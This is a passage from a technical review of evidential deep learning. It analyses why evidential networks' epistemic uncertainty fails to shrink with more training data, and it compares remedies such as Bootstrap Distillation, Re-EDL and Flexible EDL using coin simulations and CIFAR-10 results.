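This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the distance also depends on where each distribution is centred. An evidential network learns from one dataset, so its average prediction misses the centre of the reference distribution by about as much as an ordinary network's would. Suppose both distributions are roughly normal and the reference distribution has standard deviation s. An evidential network with the right spread is still 0.80s away on average, while one that reports complete certainty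 is 1.13s away. Getting the spread right removes less than a third of the distance, so a persistent distance alone doesn't prove that every λ gives the wrong spread.

Their second experiment, the 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples, avoids this problem because it measures the concentration parameters directly. Without a regulariser, these parameters kept growing with training time.

Some evidential methods, mostly for regression, use a loss that scores the average prediction instead of averaging the score over draws. Beta(9,1) and Beta(900,100) both have an average of 0.9, so this loss gives them the same score. Jürgens and colleagues found that, without a regulariser, the parameters learned with this loss varied widely between random starts.

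Jiménez and colleagues report that, for a regression method of this kind, the average variance of the reference distribution fell from 0.041 to 0.013 as the training set grew from 100 to 500 examples, while the evidential network's average variance rose from 0.003 to 0.013. The two agree at 500 examples, so someone who tested only that size would wrongly conclude that the method works. The fixed target doesn't explain the rise, because that target comes from the other kind of loss.

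### The uncertainty budget

Theorem 3.4 of Jürgens and colleagues rests on an uncertainty budget. The budget comes from an upper limit on the sum of the KL divergences from the prior, one for each training example. They describe it as a maximum, but the constraint makes it a minimum. With a flat prior, the KL divergence is minus the entropy, up to a constant, so an upper limit on total divergence is a lower limit on total entropy. The data term favours certainty and pushes the entropy down to that limit. Whether the budget is a maximum or a minimum, λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, regardless of how much uncertainty the data warrant.

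At the fixed target, an input's total concentration does not depend on its location. An isolated input gets the same total as one surrounded by others, although predictions would probably vary more across retrained networks for the isolated one.

The theorem shows only that some λ gives a mismatch, and its proof uses a λ small enough that the budget is less than the uncertainty in the reference distribution. But finding a λ that gives a good match would require knowing the reference distribution, and Jürgens and colleagues note in their conference slides that practitioners mostly choose λ by heuristics.

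### Simulated coin tosses

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) ran a simpler simulation with no network. They drew between 10 and 100,000 labels from a fair coin, and from a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. They searched for the second-order distribution that minimised a loss made up of squared error and an entropy regulariser. To keep the search manageable, they considered only mixtures of two Dirichlets.

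They measured uncertainty by dividing the range of possible probabilities into about 1,000 bins and calculating the entropy in bits. An entropy of 0 means all the probability is in one bin, and 9.97 means the distribution is flat. The table gives their averages over ten runs for the fair coin. The last column gives the entropy calculated at the fixed target, where the regulariser applies to every example.

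| λ | 10 labels | 1,000 labels | 100,000 labels | Fixed target (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 | 9.71 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 | 9.96 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 | 9.97 |

In the first row, the learner has no regulariser and is completely certain after ten tosses, which agrees with Bengs and colleagues' Theorem 1. In the other rows, uncertainty falls steadily as labels accumulate, although they conclude that it does not decrease with sample size.

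This is probably because the simulation applied the regulariser once per dataset, as Bayes' rule does, and not once per example, as in the theorems. With a single regulariser and squared error, the minimiser is approximately a normal distribution with variance λ/(2N). For λ = 0.1 and 1,000 labels, its entropy is 4.87 bits, the same as in the table. The formula gives the same value for λ = 10 and 100,000 labels, which also matches the table. It fits most of the results for λ of 0.1 and above, but not those for λ = 0.00001, where the reported entropy is zero even with ten labels and the formula gives about 1.5 bits.

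These simulations therefore do not support the claim that uncertainty stays level as data grows, which is based instead on the derivation of the fixed target. They do show how much the estimate depends on λ. After 1,000 tosses of the same coin, the entropy ranges from 0 to 8.19 bits depending on λ.

### How far small simulations reach

A small simulation can disprove the general claim that evidential networks report epistemic uncertainty faithfully. They fail to do so even for a smooth curve with one input, where researchers can check the answer, so nobody can assume the size of their estimates is right on harder problems.

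But these simulations cannot show how large the error would be in an image classifier with millions of weights. Jürgens and colleagues varied the dataset size only tenfold, and their main comparison used a single λ. Their reference distribution is also approximate, because with 100 retrained networks, only two or three predictions lie beyond each end of a 95% interval. The simulations also don't rule out useful rankings, and Jürgens and colleagues accept that many applications only require knowing which of two inputs is more uncertain.

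### Would a Bayesian use the same standard?

A Bayesian could object to the reference distribution because it describes the predictions a learner might have made from other datasets, whereas a Bayesian's uncertainty depends on the dataset actually observed. Bengs and two colleagues had argued that learning about epistemic uncertainty is "necessarily Bayesian", because the true probability is a constant and nobody can observe samples of it. Two years later, all three helped propose the reference distribution.

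The two standards can differ considerably when there is little data. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and two people each toss it ten times. One sees ten heads and the other sees seven. Starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, the first person arrives at a Beta(11,1) posterior, with a standard deviation of 0.077, and the second at Beta(8,4), with a standard deviation of 0.131. For an ordinary learner that predicts the observed frequency of heads, the reference distribution has a standard deviation of 0.095 in both cases.

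A worse problem arises with a coin that always lands heads. Every dataset gives the same estimate, so the reference distribution is a point mass after a single toss. Someone who does not know that the coin always lands heads should not be certain after one toss. Yet an unregularised evidential learner would match the reference distribution perfectly, because it reports a point mass at any sample size.

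So the objection is a good one for small datasets, but it doesn't justify the evidential estimate on large ones. For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the reference distribution and the Bayesian's belief both have a standard deviation of about 0.0095 after 1,000 tosses and 0.00095 after 100,000. The evidential minimiser with λ = 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.031 after both. By either standard, it is about three times too wide at 1,000 tosses and more than 30 times too wide at 100,000.

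*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) proves a more general version of this agreement. It compares Bayesian mutual information with a bootstrap estimate, made by retraining a model on randomly reweighted copies of one dataset. As the number of examples N grows, the ratio of the two estimates approaches 1, and both shrink in proportion to 1/N. For a coin, the paper's formula reduces to 1/(2N), the value that the large-S approximation gives for a learner who has counted N labels. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities exactly and that the data identify a unique set of parameters. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks, so the agreement is less certain there than for coins.

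Liu and colleagues distinguish distributional uncertainty from uncertainty about the weights, which suggests another objection. The reference distribution measures variation between retrained networks, and on their account the Dirichlet leaves this variation out, so a mismatch is to be expected. But the mismatch still misleads a user who reads the spread of the Dirichlet as an estimate of how much the prediction would change with different training data.

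In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a standard called epistemic calibration, which compares a model's output with observed labels. Among all inputs for which the model outputs the same second-order distribution, the fraction of positive labels must equal the mean of that distribution. Equivalently, the variance of the distribution must equal the mean squared distance between draws from it and that fraction.

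The second condition does not test the size of the spread. The mean squared distance is always the variance plus the squared error of the average, so it equals the variance whenever the average is right, however large the variance is. If 90% of the labels in a group are positive, Beta(9,1) and Beta(900,100) both pass. A network could meet this standard while reporting the same epistemic uncertainty after a hundred examples as after a million.

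## Classifiers trained on growing datasets

Experiments on images had already shown epistemic uncertainty falling as training data grew, as people expected, before the criticism of evidential methods began. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) trained networks on a quarter, half and all of two datasets. One network estimated each pixel's distance from the camera in Make3D (400 training images), and another assigned each pixel in CamVid (367 street scenes) to one of 11 classes. They measured epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, as the variance over 50 runs of the same image.

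| Share of training data | Make3D epistemic variance | Make3D aleatoric variance | CamVid epistemic variance (×10⁻³) | CamVid aleatoric entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 7.73 | 0.506 | 1.96 | 0.106 |
| Half | 4.38 | 0.521 | 1.66 | 0.156 |
| All | 2.78 | 0.485 | 1.36 | 0.111 |

Epistemic uncertainty fell each time the training set grew, while aleatoric uncertainty had no clear trend. With four times the data, epistemic uncertainty dropped by a factor of 2.8 on Make3D and 1.4 on CamVid, whereas that of a Bayesian counting labels would drop by a factor of four. The dropout rate was 0.2 at every dataset size, so epistemic uncertainty would not necessarily fall to zero with more data. On indoor scenes, which are unlike the street scenes in CamVid, the CamVid network's epistemic variance was several times higher and rose slightly with more training data, from 10.9 to 11.8.

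### Accuracy rises while the estimate stays level

Shen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on four evidential methods: Belief Matching, the reverse-KL version of Prior Networks, Posterior Networks, and Natural Posterior Networks. Natural Posterior Networks are a later variant of Posterior Networks that use one density model for all classes instead of one per class.

The experiments used two datasets. One was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with training sets ranging from roughly 1,000 images to 10,000 or more. The other contained simulated points in a plane, drawn from three Gaussian clusters, with training sets ranging from roughly 100 points to 1,000 or more. The networks were trained at each size, then evaluated on held-out data for accuracy and average mutual information. The default regulariser strength was λ = 0.0001, and each reported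 value is an average over five runs.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose steeply as the training set grew, on a plot whose axis is marked from 40% to 80%, while mutual information stayed almost constant for all four methods. The uncertainty estimates alone could not distinguish a network trained on 1,000 images from one trained on 10,000, although the second was far more accurate.

The simulated points gave a similar result on a much easier problem. The cluster centres were at (−2, 3), (0, 0) and (2, 3), and the variance was 0.25, so fewer than one point in a thousand lay closer to another cluster's centre than to its own. Accuracy was close to 100%, so the networks had little left to learn about points like those in the training data, but they still reported some epistemic uncertainty.

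The nearly level curve for Posterior Networks means that training cancelled most of the effect of the count of training examples built into their architecture. The theory had left open how much of that effect training would cancel.

### Theory does not explain the level

With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, ν is 10,000, so the fixed target derived earlier implies a total concentration of 10,010. The exact formula then gives a mutual information ranging from 0.00038 nats for an image with only one possible label to 0.00045 nats for an image that is equally likely to belong to any class. The table repeats the calculation for other settings.

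| Setting | Total concentration at the target | Predicted mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters, ν = 10,000 | 10,003 | 0.00008 to 0.0001 |
| CIFAR-10, ν = 10,000 | 10,010 | 0.00038 to 0.00045 |
| CIFAR-10, ν = 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.0038 to 0.0044 |
| CIFAR-10, ν = 100 | 110 | 0.035 to 0.040 |

The published CIFAR-10 curves are higher than the prediction for λ = 0.0001. Their logarithmic axis is marked at 0.01 and 0.1 nats and stops short of 0.001, so every plotted value is at least twice the prediction. A value of 0.01 would be more than 20 times the prediction and would correspond to a total concentration of about 400 instead of 10,010. Prior Networks may be an exception, because Shen and colleagues give ν as 100 or 1,000 for that method, which puts the target within the plotted range.

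One of several likely reasons for the gap is that the loss barely changes near its minimum. For an image with an unambiguous label, raising the total concentration from 1,000 to 10,010 lowers the data term by only about 0.008 nats, so the concentration rises slowly as the loss nears its minimum.

Early stopping probably matters too. Training on CIFAR-10 lasted at most 100 passes through the data and ended sooner if results on a separate validation set stopped improving. If a network puts all its evidence on the wrong class of a validation image, the data term of the loss for that image is 5.2 nats at a total concentration of 100 and 9.8 nats at 10,010. A network that still makes mistakes can therefore have its lowest validation loss well before it reaches the target.

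The average over test images can also obscure differences between them. If 90% of the images were at the target and the other 10% had a mutual information of 0.1 nats, the average would be about 0.01 nats.

So the theorem doesn't explain the level of the curves, and it only partly explains their flatness. It shows that a larger dataset does not itself push the network towards a narrower Dirichlet. But a network that starts well short of its target could still move closer to it as the dataset grows, and its uncertainty would then fall for a while. The networks trained on larger datasets also had more updates in which to do this. With 64 images per update, 100 passes take about 1,600 updates on 1,000 images and 15,700 on 10,000. The theorem alone did not guarantee that the estimates would stay level, but in the experiments they did.

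### The missing model uncertainty

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single set of weights. Full Bayesian prediction depends on the dataset through the distribution over weights, since more data rules out more possible weights.

Many sets of weights may fit 1,000 images equally well but give different predictions for the next one, and those differences are the usual measure of how much the data leave undecided. Keeping only one set leaves no predictions to compare. The network still has to output a width for the Dirichlet, and the training labels don't specify it. The loss therefore supplies an artificial target, and ν sets that target's width.

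This diagnosis is too strong for a coin. Someone who counts tosses has no network weights to be uncertain about, yet reaches the right belief by applying the prior once instead of once per toss. This is harder for a network because it also learns from similar inputs, so it has no exact count of labels to use. Retraining the network on different data is one way to find out how far the data determine its predictions.

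### Bootstrap Distillation

The remedy Shen and colleagues propose does this retraining first, and then compresses the results into one evidential network. They call it Bootstrap Distillation, after the bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates uncertainty by resampling a dataset. The procedure is:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each containing 80% of the examples, without repeating any example within a subset.
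2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset with cross-entropy.
3. Run every training image through all 100 classifiers, which gives 100 sets of class probabilities per image.
4. Train one network to output, for each image, the Dirichlet under which those 100 predictions are most probable.

At the start of the last step, they soften the classifiers' predictions towards equal probabilities, then gradually remove the softening, which makes training more stable.

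The best-fitting Dirichlet is narrow when the 100 classifiers give an image similar probabilities and wide when they disagree. Unlike in ordinary evidential training, no ν fixes its total concentration in advance.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the distilled network's mutual information fell steadily as the training set grew. The plot's axis extends down to about 0.001 nats, lower than the four other methods needed. Two earlier methods also distil several predictions into one Dirichlet. EnD² takes the predictions from networks trained from different random starts, and S2D takes them from dropout. The plot includes neither method, so it doesn't show whether the resampling was necessary or whether any group of networks would have produced the fall.

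Most of the extra computation is in training. Training a hundred classifiers, each on 80% of the data, takes about 80 times as much computation as training one on all of it for the same number of passes, and distillation adds more. Shen and colleagues also tried 5, 10, 20 and 50 classifiers and found that larger numbers improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs, especially with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. After training, the distilled network needs only one forward pass per image, so it still suits systems that have to respond quickly.

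### What a tenfold range can show

An experiment over a limited range of dataset sizes cannot establish what happens with unlimited data. If mutual information follows the 1/N rule, ten times the data should reduce it tenfold, and if it follows 1/√N, about threefold. A nearly level curve rules out both rates over the range tested, but not a very slow decline, such as 11% for each tenfold increase in data, or one that begins at a million images.

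A falling curve doesn't establish the limit either. Suppose an estimate equals 0.001 + 10/N after training on N examples. It falls from 0.011 at 1,000 examples to 0.002 at 10,000 and 0.00101 at a million, but its limit is 0.001, not zero. The plot for Bootstrap Distillation therefore cannot confirm that its uncertainty eventually vanishes. Shen and colleagues expect that it does, and suggest proving it by showing that the variance of trained networks' predictions shrinks to zero, but they leave the proof to future work.

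The claim that evidential uncertainty persists with unlimited data rests on a proof for ideal networks at any scale and an experiment on real networks at commonly used sizes. The evidence on Bootstrap Distillation is weaker because it comes only from the experiment so far.

### The right rate but possibly the wrong size

An estimate can also shrink at the right rate and still be too small. Consider the simplest learner, one that predicts the average of N observations. If the observations have variance s², the average has a sampling variance of s²/N. Now draw subsets of m observations without replacement and calculate the average of each. Across subsets, the variance is

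(s²/m) · (1 − m/N).

With m = 0.8N, this equals 0.25 · s²/N, a quarter of the true sampling variance. The estimates vary too little between subsets because any two subsets share, on average, 80% of their observations. The factor of a quarter is the same for every N, so a plot against dataset size would have exactly the right slope.

For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the probability of heads estimated from 1,000 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.0095, but estimates from the 80% subsets have a standard deviation of only 0.0047. When the spread is small, mutual information is proportional to the variance, so it is also a quarter of what it should be. A Dirichlet fitted to these estimates would be as narrow as one appropriate for 4,000 tosses. Subsets of half the data would give the right variance in this example, as would the standard bootstrap, which draws N observations with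 replacement.

The calculation is more complicated for neural networks because they also differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Jain and Bates separated the two sources and found that randomness in training contributed more to the uncertainty than randomness in the data. Using 80% subsets understates only the part of the uncertainty that comes from the data. If training randomness made up 80% of the total variance, for example, the subsets would capture 85% of the total.

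Jain and Bates suggest that averaging over more networks may reduce the estimated epistemic uncertainty more effectively than collecting more data. A developer who takes high uncertainty as a sign that the model needs more labels could therefore waste money on labelling.

Distillation may narrow the estimate further. The final network learns how wide to make its distributions from the training images. About 80 of the 100 classifiers were trained on each of these images and its label, so they are likely to agree more about it than about a new image. Shen and colleagues describe the method as a practical approximation to the reference distribution, but their evidence that it quantifies epistemic uncertainty faithfully is that the estimate falls as the dataset grows, which does not test whether the estimate is the right size.

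### Do the networks come to agree?

The remedy assumes that, as the dataset grows, the networks that training could produce come to agree on in-distribution inputs while still disagreeing on out-of-distribution ones. Shen and colleagues state this assumption openly, and experiments with ensembles support the in-distribution part over some of the range of dataset sizes.

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) describes an ensemble of ten image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. Epistemic uncertainty on familiar inputs rose as the training set grew to about 1,000 images, then fell, as expected, with more data. With small training sets, uncertainty was about the same for images the ensemble got wrong as for images it got right, whereas large training sets separated the two groups clearly. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also found that epistemic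 uncertainty did not decrease steadily with more data in several established methods, although it tested only simple fully connected networks.

Disagreement between networks can shrink even when the data stay the same. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) fitted small networks to four training points, averaged them in groups, and measured the disagreement between the groups. Larger groups disagreed less, because averaging removes the differences between networks. Wider single networks also disagreed less. The paper suggests that this is because a large network itself acts as an ensemble. An estimate based on retraining therefore depends on network size as well as dataset size.

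Longer training can also reduce the reported epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) includes a problem whose correct epistemic uncertainty is always 0.368 nats. As training continued, the mutual information from ensembles of eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats. Training length may also confound the Bootstrap Distillation curve. If its classifiers followed the same schedule as the other networks, those with more data were also trained for more updates, which may account for some of their growing agreement. Repeating the experiment with the same number of updates at every dataset size would separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

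### Tests on graphs and a competing method

Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026) report the closest replication so far in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*. The task is to classify the nodes of a graph, which might be scientific papers linked by citations. Nodes depend on one another, so adding some can change the problem instead of providing more information about the same one. To avoid this, the researchers simulated graphs from models in which a small graph has the same distribution as a piece cut from a larger one. Each training set contained all the nodes of the previous one.

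Meneghini and colleagues extended the analysis of the fixed target to the main evidential methods for graphs and found the same dependence on training settings. In their simulations, the evidential estimates still depended on those settings and did not narrow enough as the graphs grew. Ensembles trained on resampled graphs did better. Their uncertainty also fell more than that of ordinary ensembles, whose members differ only in the randomness of their training, which suggests that resampling itself helps. Meneghini and colleagues kept the whole ensemble rather than distilling it, and they call it a "candidate" for an estimate that vanishes in the limit.

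*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) proposes MoDEX, a different kind of evidential method that uses a single network to output a weighted mixture of Dirichlets, one for each class. The fixed-target theorem does not cover MoDEX because its loss has no term pulling the output towards a flat Dirichlet. In principle, its uncertainty could therefore fall as the training set grows, without the need to train 100 networks.

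However, such a fall would be hard to interpret. MoDEX measures epistemic uncertainty by the total variance of the class probabilities, which falls when predictions become more confident, even if the total concentration stays the same. For example, if a two-class Dirichlet keeps a total concentration of 99 while its mean probability for one class rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the total variance falls fivefold, from 0.0048 to 0.00095, but mutual information hardly changes, from 0.0050 to 0.0049 nats. Since accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with more data, total variance could fall there even if the network's total concentration did not depend on how much data it was trained on.

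MoDEX can also report aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic when an image is ambiguous. Its epistemic estimate includes the disagreement between the Dirichlets in its mixture, and training pushes their weights towards the true label distribution. For an image that is equally likely to be a ship or an aeroplane, the two corresponding weights should each approach one half. Those two Dirichlets favour different classes, so their disagreement can persist even with unlimited data. Most CIFAR-10 images have one clear label, so an average over that dataset is a poor test for this fault.

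## Changing the regulariser, the prior evidence and the loss

Most proposed repairs to evidential deep learning keep the single network and change one part of its training. A simple check shows whether such a change can make the estimate follow the data. Suppose a learner has N labels for one input, and class k makes up a fraction f_k of them. If ℓ(α, k) is the loss for an example with label k, the average loss is

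Σ f_k · ℓ(α, k).

The dataset size N does not appear in the loss ℓ, so any output that minimises the loss for ten labels also minimises it for 100,000 labels in the same proportions. This is true of any such ℓ, including those that the fixed-target theorem does not cover. Dataset size can affect the output if N enters the loss or the architecture explicitly. It can also affect the output indirectly, because a network trained on more examples usually makes more confident predictions and gets more updates.

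Uncertainty about an input should fall when new data are informative about that input and otherwise stay the same, so an estimate that simply falls as data are added is not enough either.

### Regulariser strength

With the target α₀ + ν·η(x) and ν = 1/λ, a smaller λ lowers the floor under the reported epistemic uncertainty but doesn't remove it. It also changes the reported aleatoric uncertainty. Shen and colleagues confirmed this in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the simulated clusters. A CIFAR-10 image with only one possible label has no aleatoric uncertainty, yet the value calculated from the target is 0.009 nats when λ = 0.0001 and 1.49 nats when λ = 0.1. The maximum for ten classes is 2.30 nats.

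An obvious remedy is to tie λ to the dataset by setting λ = 1/N. Then ν = N, and the target becomes

α = α₀ + N·η(x).

The total concentration is now W + N, and mutual information falls roughly as (K − 1)/(2N). For repeated tosses of one coin, the result matches Bayes' rule exactly, because N regularisers, each with weight 1/N, add up to one prior.

The problem arises when there is more than one input. Suppose a dataset contains 990 tosses of coin A and ten tosses of coin B, nine of which are heads. A Bayesian who counts labels has a Beta(10,2) posterior for coin B, with a mutual information of 0.038 nats. With λ = 1/1,000, the evidential target for coin B is Beta(901,101), with a mutual information of 0.0005 nats, as if coin B had been tossed 1,000 times.

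If coin A is tossed 99,000 more times, N rises to 100,000 and the target for coin B narrows to Beta(90,001, 10,001). Coin B's reported uncertainty falls a hundredfold, although nobody has tossed coin B again. This schedule would still look perfect on a plot of average uncertainty against dataset size.

The coins need different values of λ, 1/990 for A and 1/10 for B. Choosing λ this way for images would require knowing how many training examples count as evidence about each image, which is roughly what the epistemic estimate was supposed to measure.

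It is also unclear whether real networks would follow the schedule. The default λ of 0.0001 in the experiments by Shen and colleagues happens to equal 1/N for 10,000 images, and most of their CIFAR-10 networks reported far more uncertainty than the corresponding target. Changing the target with N has little effect on a network that doesn't get close to it.

### Prior evidence

Each class usually starts with prior evidence α₀ = 1. Reducing it towards zero still leaves a total concentration of ν, so the prior cannot be causing the floor. The table shows the target for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, with ν = 10 and unlimited tosses.

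| Prior evidence per class | Target | Average probability of heads | Mutual information (nats) | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Beta(9.01, 1.01) | 0.899 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| 1 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.833 | 0.038 | 0.17 |
| 10 | Beta(19, 11) | 0.633 | 0.016 | 0.67 |

A smaller prior mostly removes the bias in the predicted probability. Mutual information rises slightly because the total concentration is a little lower. Vacuity falls sharply, but only because its numerator is the prior weight W, so differences in vacuity between networks with different priors reflect the priors as much as the evidence.

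Chen and colleagues made the prior weight adjustable in two methods, R-EDL and its successor Re-EDL, arguing that a fixed weight can distort the predicted probabilities. If a network outputs 100 units of evidence for one of 100 classes and none for the others, prior evidence of 1 per class gives that class a probability of only 101/200, or about 0.5. With prior evidence of 0.1 per class, the probability would be 0.91. They chose the prior evidence using validation data, with 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Adjusting the prior weight is a sensible way to correct distorted probabilities, but it gives the network no information about how much data it was trained on.

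### The penalty in the original method

The original regulariser, unlike the one that Shen and colleagues analysed, exempts the true class, so evidence for the correct answer costs nothing.

Consider an input whose label is always the same. The best the network can do is output no evidence for the wrong classes, which makes the penalty zero whatever λ is. With the squared-error loss, what remains simplifies to

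(K − 1)(K + 2) / (S(S + 1)).

This falls towards zero as the total concentration S grows, so no finite S minimises it. For clean labels, the original method behaves like training without a regulariser, and the evidence grows until something else stops it. In practice, it stops growing because the loss becomes nearly flat. With ten classes, the loss is 0.011 at S = 100 and 0.0001 at S = 1,000.

Noisy labels change this, because every class is sometimes the wrong one. Take two classes with true probabilities η and 1 − η. When the label is the first class, the penalty applies to evidence for the second, and the other way round. For large S, the average penalty grows like λ · ln S, while the spread of the distribution costs about 2η(1 − η)/S. The sum is smallest near

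S = 2η(1 − η)/λ.

So ambiguous inputs again have a fixed target that does not depend on N. With λ = 0.001, S is about 180 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and about 500 for a fair coin. Even after unlimited tosses of both, the method would report nearly three times as much epistemic uncertainty about the first coin's probability as about the second's, because the coins differ in aleatoric uncertainty.

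The original schedule raises λ to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, and the approximation no longer applies at that value. Minimising the loss numerically for the nine-in-ten coin gives roughly Beta(5.5, 1), with a mutual information of 0.065 nats, which is more than a Bayesian reports after ten tosses.

The exemption greatly affects how much evidence a network produces. Chen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with this schedule and measured an average of 283 units of evidence for the true class of a test image and 1.7 for all the other classes combined. If the penalty had covered every class, with the cross-entropy loss and λ = 1, the target would have been one unit of evidence in total. When they removed the penalty, the averages rose to 1,123 and 49.

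The exact fixed target therefore describes the original method poorly on clean images. One would expect the method's reported uncertainty to depend on label noise, confidence and training time, and to have no simple relation to dataset size. Yoon and Kim (2025) found roughly this in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*. They trained the method on CIFAR-10 subsets of 500 to 50,000 images, and its average epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set showed no consistent trend.

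### Fitting only the average

R-EDL changes the data term as well as the prior. Chen and colleagues object that the variance part of the original squared-error loss keeps demanding more evidence for the true class without limit, which encourages overconfidence. They drop it and score only the average prediction, α_k/S. Re-EDL also drops the penalty, leaving

Σ (y_k − α_k/S)²

where y_k is 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others.

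Multiplying every α_k by the same number leaves this loss unchanged, so, like the regression losses that score only the average prediction, it does not distinguish Beta(9,1) from Beta(900,100).

The prior evidence sets a minimum for the total concentration. With ten classes and α₀ = 0.8, the nine wrong classes have a combined concentration of at least 7.2. A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 therefore needs a total of at least 72, and one that gives it 0.99 needs at least 720. More data usually makes a network more confident, so its evidence can rise too. Above the minimum, the total depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the length of training. Re-EDL has no floor set by λ, but nothing ties its evidence to the number of examples either.

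Chen and colleagues tested every combination of the three changes on CIFAR-10. The detection score in the table measures how well vacuity ranks familiar images ahead of images from six other datasets, and a perfect score is 100. Each score is an average over five runs, shown with its standard deviation.

| Change to the original method | Accuracy (%) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 82.3 ± 1.0 |
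| Adjustable prior | 89.3 | 83.8 ± 1.2 |
| No variance term | 88.3 | 82.4 ± 1.4 |
| No penalty | 90.2 | 84.5 ± 1.5 |
| Adjustable prior, no variance term (R-EDL) | 90.1 | 83.7 ± 1.1 |
| Adjustable prior, no penalty | 90.3 | 84.5 ± 1.8 |
| No variance term, no penalty | 90.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| All three (Re-EDL) | 90.1 | 85.5 ± 1.4 |

Removing the penalty helped most. Making the prior adjustable added 1.4 points to the original method but only 0.3, well within the variation between runs, once the other two changes were in place. The scores don't measure whether the estimate shrinks with data, because they depend only on the order of the estimates.

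The same paper does vary the amount of training data in its few-shot experiments, where a classifier learns five new classes from 1, 5 or 20 images of each. Re-EDL's detection score, again using vacuity, rose from 75.6 with 1 image per class to 83.4 with 5 and 86.1 with 20. More examples made it better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, but it could have improved without its uncertainty on familiar images falling.

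### Losses outside the theorem

Fisher-information EDL, a 2023 variant, is the main classification loss that Shen and colleagues could not fit into their proof. Like the squared-error loss, it treats the label as a noisy measurement of the class probabilities, but the noise level depends on the network's output. The loss sets this level using the Fisher information of the Dirichlet, which measures how sensitive the Dirichlet's density is to changes in its concentration parameters.

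This reweights the errors. Because the errors in the class probabilities sum to zero, most of the Fisher matrix cancels, and the squared error for class k is weighted by ψ′(α_k), the derivative of the digamma function. This weight is 1.64 when α_k is 1 and 0.01 when α_k is 100, so errors on classes with plenty of evidence count for much less. The noise model also adds a term that rises with the evidence, which discourages very large totals.

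The theorem fails here because turning a loss into a KL divergence from a target requires a normalising constant. In this variant the constant changes with the network's output, so dropping it would move the minimum. Shen and colleagues expect the network to fit another arbitrary target, possibly a better one. They do not derive this target, but the check at the start of this section still applies. Each term in the loss depends on a single example and none contains N, so adding labels in the same proportions cannot move the minimum.

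Shen and colleagues also replaced the usual loss with one that has no Bayesian motivation. It penalises the squared difference between ln α and ln(α₀ + ν·e_y), where e_y marks the observed class. On the simulated clusters, maps of the reported uncertainty looked much the same as with the usual loss. The loss made less difference than whether a method used a density model or out-of-distribution training data.

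But the substitute would do badly on ambiguous inputs. It averages logarithms, so for the nine-in-ten coin with ν = 10,000 its minimum is at about Beta(3,981, 2.5), which predicts heads with a probability of 0.9994. This problem could not have shown up on the clusters because they barely overlap.

### A count of examples in the architecture

Posterior Networks pass the check in theory, because their evidence for class k is the number of training examples in the class, N_k, multiplied by the estimated density of those examples around the input in the network's internal representation.

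On CIFAR-10 the estimate stayed nearly level anyway, and the network can cancel the count with a modest change to its internal representation. Suppose the loss is lowest when a clear image receives 10,000 units of evidence. The density at that point must then be 100 if its class has 100 training images, and 10 if it has 1,000. Shen and colleagues used a six-dimensional representation for this dataset, and stretching each dimension by 47% reduces the density tenfold. The loss doesn't penalise such a stretch, because the units of the representation are arbitrary.

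Those arbitrary units would be a problem even if the stretching stopped. N_k times a density is a number of examples per unit of volume, and converting it to a number of examples requires choosing how large a neighbourhood counts as "the same input". If a designer fitted the representation and the density separately and then froze them, evidence would grow with N_k at the right rate, but its level would still depend on the chosen volume.

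Density-aware EDL (DAEDL), a 2024 method that uses density at prediction time, also showed no consistent trend as the training data grew in Yoon and Kim's experiment.

### Flexible EDL

Yoon and Kim's own method has the best experimental result of the recent redesigns. Flexible EDL replaces the Dirichlet with a weighted mixture of K Dirichlets,

Σ p_k · Dir(α + τ·e_k),

in which each component adds τ units of evidence to a different class. The network outputs α, the weights p and the extra evidence τ for each input. If τ = 1 and the weights are proportional to α, the mixture collapses to an ordinary Dirichlet. The extra outputs cost little, and prediction is only 1.3% slower than with the original method.

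The reported epistemic uncertainty fell with each increase in training set size across the seven CIFAR-10 subsets, which ranged from 500 to 50,000 images, a wider range than Shen and colleagues used. This would satisfy a user who only wants an estimate that goes down as the training set grows.

The cause of the fall is less clear. The loss is the squared error averaged over the mixture plus the squared error of the weights p, with no regulariser on α. By the reasoning of Bengs and colleagues' Theorem 1, a perfectly flexible network would minimise this loss with a point mass at any sample size, so with ideal training it would report no epistemic uncertainty after 500 images or after 50,000. Any epistemic uncertainty the real network reports therefore comes from incomplete training and from limits on the network, such as spectral normalisation, which caps how strongly each layer can amplify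 its input. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method still relies on external regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty.

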